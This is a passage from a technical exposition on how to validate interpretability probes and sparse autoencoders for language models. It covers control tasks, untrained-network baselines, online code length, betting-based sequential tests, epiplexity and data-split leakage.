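Hewitt and Liang then tried several ways of limiting the probes. For parts of speech, shrinking the hidden layer worked best. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real tags only from 97.3% to 97.2%, but lowered accuracy on the random tags from 92.8% to 80.6%. Ten units are apparently enough to separate the grammatical classes but not to keep thousands of individual words apart. A similar bottleneck in the linear probe raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0.

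Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a table. On the dependency task, it lowered accuracy on the real task too much, and weight decay worked better. Weight decay raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2, though real-task accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. Only some strengths of weight decay worked, so a researcher would have to search for one that does.

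Dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not reliably increase selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it slightly lowered the part-of-speech selectivity of both probes with hidden layers. It helped some dependency probes. The simplest of these, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, gained the most, with selectivity rising from 6.6 to 16.7. Early stopping made little difference for parts of speech but helped the dependency probes with hidden layers.

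Researchers mostly use dropout and early stopping to narrow the gap between training and validation performance. When the same words appear in both the training and validation data, memorising them improves performance on both, so there may be hardly any gap. A researcher who stops training at the lowest validation loss may therefore do so only after the probe has memorised most of the vocabulary.

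Researchers disagree about whether a more selective probe gives a truer picture of the representation. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in a company name such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while linear probes did so less often. They suspected that the larger probes were combining signs of plurality and of names in a way that the representation did not. Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that the larger probes misrepresent the representation less often, because they were more accurate overall. The two kinds of probe differed in accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the errors are weak evidence for either side.

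### Probing a network that has learned nothing

A control task keeps the trained network and replaces the labels, whereas Zhang and Bowman kept the real labels and replaced the trained network with an LSTM with random weights. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and they trained it on different amounts of data. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy for the first layer of the untrained network and for the best trained network, which was always a language model that read text in both directions.

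| Probe training data | Most frequent tag for each word | Untrained network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network was only 3.3 points behind. Each word starts with its own random vector, and the LSTM mixes in some information about the surrounding words even with random weights, so the resulting vector can identify the word and its neighbours. Zhang and Bowman suggested that a probe with enough data memorises which of these vectors go with which tags. With 1% of the data, it has seen too few of them and does worse than a simple table of words.

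To test this explanation, they trained probes to identify neighbouring words from the same vectors. The untrained networks did better at this than every trained network. The trained networks' advantage in tagging is therefore unlikely to have come from the same kind of memorisation, since their vectors revealed less about which words were nearby.

The untrained network's first layer also gave higher probe accuracy than its second (93.7% against 90.5%), as in most of the trained networks. A peak at a particular layer, which researchers might have attributed to learning, can therefore come from the architecture alone.

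### What a good score on an untrained network refutes

If a probe on an untrained network scores 93.7%, the same score on a trained network is hardly evidence that the network learned parts of speech during training, because the score is about as probable without that learning as with it (a likelihood ratio near 1).

The baseline is consistent with the claim that the vectors contain information about parts of speech, because both networks encode the sentence, and the sentence determines most of the tags. It is also consistent with a real relation in the data, since the probe predicted human annotations of new sentences.

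A high probe score on an untrained network doesn't prove that the trained network learned nothing. When scores are close to 100%, it helps to compare error rates. With all the data, the probe made about twice as many errors on the untrained network as on the best trained one (6.3% against 3.0%). With 1% of the data, it made about five times as many (25.5% against 5.2%). A researcher who ran only the comparison with all the data would underestimate the effect of training.

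Nearly equal scores can have different causes. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from the untrained LSTM. On random tags, the scores were 65.2% and 75.7%, so words were harder to identify from ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe relied less on word identity there and more on something the network had learned, although the part-of-speech scores alone suggest that training the LSTM added almost nothing. They similarly questioned the common view that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second, because the first layer gives 0.6 points more accuracy but 5.4 points less selectivity. These comparisons are suggestive but not conclusive, because the control score does not measure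 how the probe predicts the real tags.

Their "untrained" network also kept trained word vectors, whereas Zhang and Bowman's used random ones. Trained word vectors already contain a good deal of grammatical information, so a baseline that keeps them tests only what the layers above add.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A similar problem has appeared in newer work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a language model's activations from a much larger set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. It needs no labels, so it isn't a probe in the usual sense. But when its reconstruction loss falls and its latents seem to stand for recognisable concepts, researchers similarly infer that the language model probably represents those concepts.

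Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For a sample of 100 latents per autoencoder, another language model described each latent based on texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the latent. The scores on this task overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest model. The gap was wider for the smallest model.

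In another version, the team replaced a token's usual vector with fresh random noise each time the token occurred in the trained model's input, and scores fell close to chance. Even a random network responds consistently to a word if the word always has the same input vector, which appears to be enough to produce latents that are easy to describe. For example, one latent from a late layer of a random model responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and its automatic description was about nouns for people or entities with authority.

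Part of the explanation may be that random weights preserve sparsity already present in a layer's input. Suppose the input vectors are sparse combinations of certain directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an autoencoder can still find a sparse description. In toy experiments, random networks with nonlinear layers sometimes made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much this contributes in full-sized transformers.

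Trained and random models did differ in the entropy of the tokens that activated each latent, which is low if the latent responds to a single token and high if it responds to many. This entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. The paper therefore does not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. Earlier experiments on one-layer transformers and on models of board games had also found clear differences between trained and random networks.

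In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They report that, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability of latents (0.87 against 0.90), prediction of labelled concepts from individual latents (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

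One of these baselines was only partly random, because each latent's direction could move during training as long as its cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A latent can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to its starting one, whereas unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This baseline can therefore learn a good deal, so its high scores are less damaging than they first appear.

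Their test on artificial data avoids this problem because the true answer is known. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore have a low reconstruction loss and still miss most of the structure that generated the data.

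### Can a network add information at all?

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection to these comparisons. It rests on the data-processing inequality, which says that applying a function $c$ to a representation $R$ cannot increase its information about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) \ge I(T;c(R)).$$

A language model computes its vectors from the sentence, so they contain no more information about grammar than the sentence does, and exactly as much if every vector is unique. Vectors from a network with random weights are almost always unique too. With perfect probes, trained and untrained networks would therefore give the same score. Any difference in their scores must come from how easily an imperfect probe can extract the information.

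"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes replacing control tasks with control functions, which remove information from the representation. Its main example replaces each contextual vector with a vector that is the same wherever the word appears. The gain is the information about the labels $T$ that is lost when the control function $c$ is applied to the representation $R$, $I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$. The paper estimates it as the difference between the losses of two probes, one trained on each representation. For English parts of speech, BERT's gain over fastText vectors was 0.16 bits, out of a label entropy of 3.61 bits. For the grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the gain was 12% of the label entropy in English and less in the other ten languages.

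Pimentel and colleagues accept that control functions face the same objection. With perfect probes, the gain would equal the information that a sentence adds to the word itself, which depends on English rather than on BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticised the design of control tasks. Real words are often ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but a control task always gives a word the same tag. The best possible probe for a control task is therefore a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people also learn much of their language that way, especially vocabulary.

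A defender of control tasks can reply that it matters whether the probe memorised a word's tag, because a tag stored in the probe's own weights came from the annotated examples and not from the language model. Pimentel and colleagues partly allowed for this. They accepted that a language model may make grammar easier to extract, but argued that nobody had yet rigorously defined "ease", with V-information a possible exception. Zhang and Bowman's comparison at 1%, 10% and 100% of the data roughly measures ease. Description length, which can also separate real from control tasks, combines accuracy and the effort of extraction in one number.

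### When the control score depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2, using both ordinary probes and a method with no separate classifier. For the second method, they placed a sequence of trainable vectors in front of the input and trained these until GPT-2 itself predicted the right label as its next token. They repeated the experiments on a GPT-2 with random weights.

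| Method | Trained GPT-2: real / random tags | GPT-2 with random weights: real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% / 74.5% | 13.1% / 7.7% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0% / 69.6% | 47.9% / 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% / 48.8% | 38.8% / 35.8% |

On the trained model, prompting had the lowest selectivity, 19.8 points compared with 24.4 and 40.8 for the two probes, which would suggest that it learns the most on its own. On the random model, it learned the least, scoring barely above the 12.6% that comes from always choosing the most common tag. Prompting therefore ranks worst of the three methods by selectivity but best by the random-model baseline. Accuracy on the control task fell for every method when the weights were random, so it cannot depend on the probe alone.

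The result refutes the assumption as Hewitt and Liang stated it. It does not refute their use of selectivity to compare layers, which relies on the control score changing with the representation. For example, the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. Selectivity is best understood as a property of a probe and a representation together. Prompting is an unusual case because the added vectors change the activations inside GPT-2, so GPT-2's own layers may be doing some of the memorising. Prompting's low scores on the random model could mean that it learns little by itself, or just that a random network is hard to steer.

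Untrained baselines also vary widely between studies. A probe with a hidden layer scored 47.9% on the untrained GPT-2 but 93.7% on Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM. The studies differ in architecture, corpus and training time (Li and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data), so researchers need to run this baseline in their own setup rather than borrow a figure from another study.

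### Choosing a baseline

Control tasks work best for properties of words, because words recur. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences, which rarely repeat. He also describes the control dataset, a baseline he developed with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained the original model on data in which a property, such as tense, never varied and so could not help with the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the property for its task.

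These baselines answer different questions:

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Are the labels related to the inputs at all? | Labels shuffled between examples |
| Could the probe score this well by memorising recurring words? | Control task |
| Does the representation help beyond the identity of the word? | Fixed word vectors, or each word's most frequent tag |
| Did training make the property easier to extract? | Untrained network with the same architecture, at several sizes of probe training set |
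| Did the model need the property for its own task? | Control dataset, followed by interventions on the model |

Researchers sometimes use a baseline that suits a different question from the one they are asking. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to locate where vision-language models lose information about images. To check that the representations encoded useful properties and that the probes were not just learning the task, they shuffled the labels and called this a control task. If no image occurs in both training and test data, a probe trained on shuffled labels will score at chance however much it memorises. The same would happen with a probe on raw pixels, so this check cannot show that the model's visual encoder contributed anything. An untrained encoder would be a better baseline for testing that. Their main finding depends less on the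 check, because it compares stages of the same model. In LLaVA-NEXT, for example, a probe on the visual encoder identified dog breeds with 90.4% accuracy, while the model's written answers were right only 31.0% of the time.

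## Loss on the first pass through the data as a measure of structure

Shuffled labels and control tasks require extra training runs. A researcher can also get evidence of structure from a single run, without a validation set, by recording the first-pass loss, which is the loss on each example before the probe trains on it.

### Why the first epoch differs from the tenth

When a probe first predicts an example's label, its weights depend only on earlier examples. Memorising those earlier labels doesn't help with the new one unless the same items recur. The first-pass loss therefore behaves like a validation loss, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Training software usually computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights on it, so the first epoch's training curve already consists of first-pass losses.

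From the second epoch on, the probe's weights already depend on the labels it is about to predict. If a large network trains on 10,000 coin-flip labels, its expected loss is at least 0.693 nats throughout the first epoch, but its loss may be close to zero by the tenth.

The average first-pass loss includes losses from many versions of the probe, from untrained to nearly finished. None of these versions can have an expected loss below $H(T\mid R)$, so the chance loss minus the average first-pass loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, up to sampling error. The bound is usually looser than one from a finished probe and a validation set, because the early predictions are poor, but every example is used for both training and scoring.

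Leaks and shortcuts lower the first-pass loss just as they lower validation loss. If the data contain duplicates or overlapping windows, the probe may have trained on nearly the same example a few batches earlier.

### The online code length

The sum of the first-pass losses is the length of a message that encodes the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With a suitable code, a label to which the probe gives probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits. Bob already has the earlier labels, so he can train the same probe as Alice, and she never has to send the weights.

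Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied this method to neural networks. They retrained the network only at certain points, which gives the following procedure for $n$ labels in $K$ classes:

1. Fix the probe's architecture, starting weights, random seed and training method, and divide the examples into blocks.
2. Charge $\log_2 K$ bits for each label in the first block.
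3. Train the probe on all the blocks charged so far, for as many epochs as the training method requires.
4. Use this probe to predict the next block, and charge $-\log_2 q$ bits for each label, where $q$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no blocks are left. The sum of the charges is the online code length.

Training for many epochs in step 3 is harmless because the probe is scored only on the next block. Here is an invented example with 1,000 balanced binary labels:

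| Labels | Average loss (nats) | Charge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.693 (no probe yet) | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.700 | 101 |
| 201–400 | 0.665 | 192 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.630 | 545 |
| All | 0.650 | 938 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits, so the probe saves 62.

### How unlikely is a saving by luck?

If the labels are independent fair coin flips, the probability of saving at least $s$ bits is at most $2^{-s}$. This bound follows from the probabilities that the procedure gives to the $2^n$ possible label sequences. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities the probe gives to its labels. Because the probe predicts each label before using it, these products sum to one across all the sequences.

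A sequence that saves $s$ bits has a code length of $n-s$, so the procedure gave it a probability of $2^{-(n-s)}$. At most $2^{n-s}$ sequences can have a probability that high, or the total would exceed one. The coin produces each sequence with probability $2^{-n}$, so the chance of getting one of them is at most

$$2^{n-s}\times 2^{-n} = 2^{-s}.$$

For the 62 bits in the example, this is about one in 4.6 billion billion. A saving of 6.7 bits is enough for significance at the 1% level. With 1,000 labels, that means an average first-pass loss of 0.6885 nats, barely below chance.

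The bound holds for a probe of any size. It fails for losses from the tenth epoch because a probe that can memorise any labelling would give every sequence a probability close to one, and those probabilities would sum to nearly $2^n$.

Blier and Ollivier prove a broader result for $n$ labels drawn uniformly at random from $K$ classes. With probability at least $1-2^{-\delta}$, no program can describe the labels in fewer than $n\log_2 K-\delta-1$ bits, even with access to the inputs, because there are too few short programs. For example, fewer than $2^{938}$ programs are shorter than 938 bits, and each describes at most one of the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences of 1,000 coin flips.

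This result covers methods chosen after seeing the labels, but the program then has to include a full description of the method, and a few lines of training code can easily take up more than 62 bits. The simpler bound leaves out the length of the method's description because the researcher fixed the method in advance.

### What the test assumes

Fixing the rules in advance matters because a researcher who tries many probes can report the one with the shortest code. After 100 attempts, subtracting $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, from the best saving corrects for this choice, which would leave 55 bits in the example. The rules can still base decisions on earlier labels, such as when to stop training or how much weight decay to use.

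The labels must also be independent of each other. In the earlier example of 20 people with 100 EEG windows each, choosing the diagnoses by coin flip would give 2,000 labels but only 20 independent ones. If the windows are in random order, a probe that learns to recognise the people could save up to 1,980 bits, even though the diagnoses have nothing to do with brain activity.

Putting each person in a separate block does not fully solve this. If the probe assigns probability 0.6 to the correct diagnosis for all 100 of one person's windows, it saves 26 bits in total, even though a random guess would favour the correct diagnosis half the time. The test needs a single prediction per person, which can combine all of that person's windows.

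The third assumption is that the comparison uses the right label frequencies. If 90% of 1,000 labels are the same, a probe that learns only the label frequencies would save about 531 bits compared with a fair coin. If the true frequencies are known, measuring the saving against them solves this problem.

If the true class frequencies are unknown, one can use the method from *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues, 2022). It compares a model trained on earlier batches with the best model that ignores the input, fitted to the same batch on which both are scored. Fitting to that batch gives the input-free model an advantage, so the test stays valid whatever the true frequencies are. For two classes, the advantage is small, about 0.72 bits per batch on average by a standard approximation.

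### Large networks can compress real labels

The networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random labels had enough parameters to memorise their training sets. Networks of this size can't compress the labels if their weights must also be sent at 32 bits each. A million weights would take 32 million bits, while all 50,000 labels of the CIFAR-10 training set take only 166,000 bits without a model.

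With the online code, however, Blier and Ollivier sent the CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits. They sent the labels for 60,000 handwritten digits in 4,100 bits instead of 199,000. The networks that compressed the labels best were also accurate on test images, at 93% for CIFAR-10 and 99.5% for the digits. For networks this large, real labels can be told from random ones by the first-pass loss but not by the final training loss.

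The method is less sensitive when data are scarce, because a large network may make confident mistakes early. In one CIFAR-10 run, the network's predictions became better than chance after about 1,000 images, but the total code was longer than the uniform code until about 5,000 images. Someone who stopped at 3,000 would have found no saving, although the network was already learning. Blier and Ollivier reduced this delay by switching between models during the run. A larger first block would also help, if the researcher chooses its size in advance.

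Learning the $d$ weights of a linear probe from $n$ examples adds about $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits to the code, according to a classical approximation that relies on strong assumptions. With 4,096 weights and 100,000 examples, this is about 34,000 bits, or 0.34 bits per label. A relation that saves fewer bits per label than this would not shorten the code overall. Regularisation can reduce the number of added bits considerably, but a failure to compress is still only weak evidence that the data has no real structure.

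A permutation test may therefore be more sensitive on a small dataset, because it can use the finished probe's validation loss. The compression test is better when retraining takes a lot of compute or when a hundred shuffles could not produce a small enough p-value.

### Watching the curve live

Researchers often watch a loss curve during training and stop when it looks convincing. This raises the false positive rate of an ordinary significance test, because each look is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) avoids the problem by treating the test as a series of bets.

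Suppose a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each label before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the label were a coin flip. Each time, the gambler splits all of their wealth between the two labels according to the probe's probabilities. If the probe gave the correct label probability $q$, the bet multiplies the wealth by $2q$. After any number of labels, the wealth is $2^s$, where $s$ is the number of bits saved so far.

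No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average. Suppose the gambler plans to stop when their wealth reaches 100. If the chance of ever getting there were more than 1%, the expected wealth would be more than the initial 1, which is impossible. The same reasoning gives Ville's inequality: the probability that wealth in a fair game *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A researcher can therefore look at the curve after every example and stop as soon as the saving reaches $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, with at most a 1% risk of a false positive.

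Betting everything on the probe is risky when the probe is overconfident. If it gives the correct label a probability of 1%, the wealth falls to 2% of its previous value, a loss of 5.6 bits. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead bet a fraction $\lambda$ of the wealth and keep the rest. One bet then multiplies the wealth by

$$(1-\lambda) + \lambda\cdot 2q.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the same mistake leaves 51% of the wealth, a loss of about one bit. The fraction starts at zero and adapts to the results of earlier bets, up to a maximum of one half. In simulations with two overlapping bell curves, betting everything worked best when the predictor was given the true distributions, but the adaptive fraction worked better when the predictor had to learn them from the data.

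The same approach works for probes that match pairs, such as brain recordings and sounds. The test takes two true pairs at a time and swaps their partners to make two false ones. If the recordings and sounds are unrelated, the true and false pairs have the same distribution, so no predictor can be expected to tell them apart better than chance. On pairs of handwritten digits that showed the same number, this test needed half as much data as a method based on a fixed measure of similarity. The other method did better on one of the two synthetic datasets.

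In *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023) train a neural network directly to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. Their algorithm scores each new batch with the current network, updates the wealth, checks whether to stop, and only then trains on the batch. Researchers who keep this order may choose any training method, including early stopping and cross-validation on the earlier batches.

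Podkopaev and Ramdas even allow the architecture to change during the run, and they state that their tests remain valid if the data drift over time. But each bet must still be fair given everything that came before, so these tests do not solve the problem of 100 windows sharing one diagnosis.

### Real and random tags

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed evaluating a probe by its code length instead of its accuracy. They used Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, in which each word is randomly assigned a tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The probes had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and took representations from the language model ELMo as input. Voita and Titov measured accuracy on the test set and code length on the 950,028 tags in the training set.

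| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / random tags | Online code length in kilobits: real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, without context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. On the word vectors, the probe is *more* accurate on the random tags, yet their code is still much longer. A probe can eventually memorise the random tags, but it needs far more examples than it does to learn the real ones, and each poor prediction along the way adds bits to the code.

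Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on the word vectors. The random tags gave higher accuracy than the real ones in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. Changing the random seed was enough to reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

Real and random tags differ less in error rate than in code length. On layer 1, the probe's error rate was 2.5% on real tags and 8.1% on random ones, a ratio of 3.2. The ratio of the code lengths was 5.4.

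On a different corpus, Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. Encoding the part-of-speech tags took 192 kilobits with the first layer of the trained model and 294 with the first layer of the copy. The error rates were 2.2% and 4.3%, so here the relative difference was larger in error rate than in code length. The word vectors alone took 462 kilobits, so even random layers made the tags much easier to learn.

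The random tags also compress very well. With 45 possible tags, sending one without a model takes 5.49 bits. On layer 1, the random tags took about 0.55 bits each, and the real ones about 0.1. Voita and Titov measured compression against a code that treats all tags as equally likely, so part of both savings comes from learning that some tags are common. For the random tags, most of the remaining savings come from words that recur.

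This is consistent with Blier and Ollivier's proof, which assumes that the labels are independent. The compression test would correctly reject the hypothesis that the tags are independent of the words and of each other. Compression therefore shows that some regularity links the representations to the labels, but that regularity may be a lookup table the experimenter made up.

### Epiplexity

The online code length combines the uncertainty that remains after training with the extra loss on early examples, before the probe has learned the task. Voita and Titov interpret the extra loss as the size of the model, while Finzi and colleagues treat it as a measure of how much structure the data contain.

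They call the measure epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Its formal definition considers all programs that assign probabilities to the data $X$ and finish within a time limit $T$. Of these, it selects the program $P^*$ with the smallest total of

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and the second term is its expected loss on the whole dataset. The epiplexity is the length of the best program, $|P^*|$. The expected loss of that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to an observer with that much computing time. For a probe, the relevant version covers only the labels, with the representations supplied as input.

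Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a very short one that gives every outcome the same probability. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. High epiplexity requires patterns that take a long program to describe but that the observer can find and use.

### Two ways to estimate epiplexity

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Their quick estimate is the area under the first-pass loss curve above its final value:

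$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{first-pass loss}_i - \text{final model's loss}_i\right).$$

For example, if the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.6 bits over 10,000 examples and then stays there, the area is 2,000 bits. A flat curve gives zero, and a curve that drops almost immediately gives a very small area.

The quick estimate is a heuristic for two reasons. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound on anything. The argument also shows only that a program of roughly this length exists, and that program might exceed the time limit.

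Overfitting can also inflate the estimate. If a probe trains on 1,000 coin flips until it has memorised them, its final loss on those examples is zero, and the formula gives at least 1,000 bits of "structure" on average. The final loss must come from fresh examples or from a model that has not overfitted. Even then, a positive area alone is not evidence of a relation. A badly initialised probe may start at 0.9 nats on coin-flip labels and fall to 0.693, which gives a positive area even though the loss never drops below chance level. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by searching for the training settings that give the shortest total code.

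The more rigorous estimate uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on the real data. At each step, the student trains on artificial examples drawn from the teacher's predictions. Someone who has the student can reconstruct such an example from a message of roughly

$$\text{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

bits, plus a small overhead. The message is short when the two networks make similar predictions, however random the example itself is. Adding up these costs gives the length of an explicit program that rebuilds the student's weights in a known amount of time.

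This method is typically two to ten times slower than the quick one. The quick estimates were usually several times larger, but the two methods ranked similar datasets in much the same order. Finzi and colleagues warn that the rankings may not agree elsewhere. They recommend the quick estimate for rough comparisons, especially when a loss curve from an expensive training run already exists.

### Data that only look random

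Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata, rows of cells that are either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the final row from the first one.

Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the loss fell quickly and levelled off, so the epiplexity was low. Under rule 54, which produces complex but partly predictable patterns, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high. Under rule 30, the loss did not fall at all. Yet under every rule the first row completely determines the last, and each rule takes only a line of code. Someone who saw only the loss curve for rule 30 would conclude that the two rows were unrelated.

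Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true randomness. Suppose a generator turns $k$ random bits into $n$ bits. For an observer limited to polynomial time (a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size), the time-bounded entropy is more than

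$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k),$$

and the epiplexity is at most $c + n\varepsilon(k)$. Here $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(k)$ is the tiny advantage that an efficient algorithm can have in recognising the generator's output. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, their true entropy is at most 256 bits, but to such an observer they look like nearly a million bits of noise with almost no structure.

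A model that predicted the output of a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator noticeably better than chance could also distinguish that output from true randomness, which by definition no efficient algorithm can do. Cryptographers widely believe that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. A flat loss curve cannot rule out structure that is too hard for the probe to find, as with the encrypted messages discussed earlier.

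### What a large area means

A large area does not show that the probe learned something useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, regardless of what that structure is, and that a high value does not guarantee good performance on any particular task.

Voita and Titov found that the part of the code they attribute to the model was larger for random tags than for real ones. For the online code, this part is the same area that Finzi and colleagues use. By the quick estimate, a table of random word tags therefore contains more learnable structure than English parts of speech. The estimate is a reasonable measure of how much the probe had to learn, but it would be a poor guide to what ELMo represents.

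A lower loss also does not mean that a model has learned more. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and the other with the board first. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict but gave higher epiplexity. After further training, models from both formats solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

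The amount of structure also depends on the available computing power. In another experiment with rule 54, the estimated epiplexity rose with computing power, then dropped abruptly once there was enough for a model that works through the intermediate rows, probably because that model had learned the short rule. Finzi and colleagues consider such drops uncommon and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data. However, their theory gives little support for large values. They prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but this lower bound grows far more slowly than the epiplexity they estimate for some natural data.

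*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) adapts epiplexity to markets and distinguishes it from ease of learning. A trivial repeating pattern is easy to learn but has low epiplexity, while a rich dataset may have high epiplexity even if its loss falls slowly at first. Noguer i Alonso argues that the relevant quantity for investors is how much the data improve the compression of a *chosen target* beyond a benchmark, after subtracting the length of the model's description. This is closer to what a probing researcher needs than the area alone, because it excludes what the model has learned about other things.

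## Published results that depended on leaked data splits

Validation loss and first-pass loss are good evidence of real structure only if the examples are new to the probe. Researchers have repeated several published experiments with a stricter split or a noise control and found that much or all of the accuracy came from something other than the reported structure.

### How information gets across the split

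The simplest leak is an item that appears in both the training and the validation set, because a probe can memorise its label. Splitting one person's recordings between the two sets has almost the same effect. Suppose 100 people contribute 50 recordings each, and a coin flip decides each person's label, so the labels are unrelated to what the recordings measure. If a researcher trains on a random 80% of the recordings, each person has about 40 in the training set and 10 in the validation set. A probe that recognises people can learn each person's label and apply it to that person's validation recordings. Its validation accuracy will be close to 100% and its validation loss close to zero.

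If the researcher instead trains on all the recordings of 80 people and validates on the other 20, recognising the first 80 doesn't help, and the expected accuracy is 50%. A single run can still land far from 50%, because a probe that gives the same answer for all of a person's recordings makes only 20 separate guesses on the validation set, not 1,000. The standard error is therefore 11 percentage points instead of 1.6, and a score of 61% is unremarkable.

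The lower bound on mutual information holds even for the leaky split, but it applies only to these 100 people, not to new people. Within this group, a recording determines the label, much as a word determines its random tag in a control task.

Neighbouring windows from one recording leak information in the same way. As in the EEG trials described earlier, slow drift lets a probe identify which stretch of the recording a window came from and output the label it learned for that stretch.

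Preprocessing that uses the labels can also leak. Suppose 50 examples have coin-flip labels and 5,000 random measurements each. Some measurements will correlate with the labels by chance. A researcher uses all 50 examples to pick the 100 measurements that correlate most strongly with the labels, and these correlations average about 0.38 in absolute value. The researcher then sets ten examples aside for validation. Because the selection used those ten labels, a probe that adds up the chosen measurements, with the appropriate signs, will get nearly all ten right. Rescaling the inputs with a mean computed on all the examples leaks far less because it doesn't use the labels.

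Repeated use of the test set, as in the prediction contest described earlier, is a slower version of the same mistake.

### Several recordings of one person

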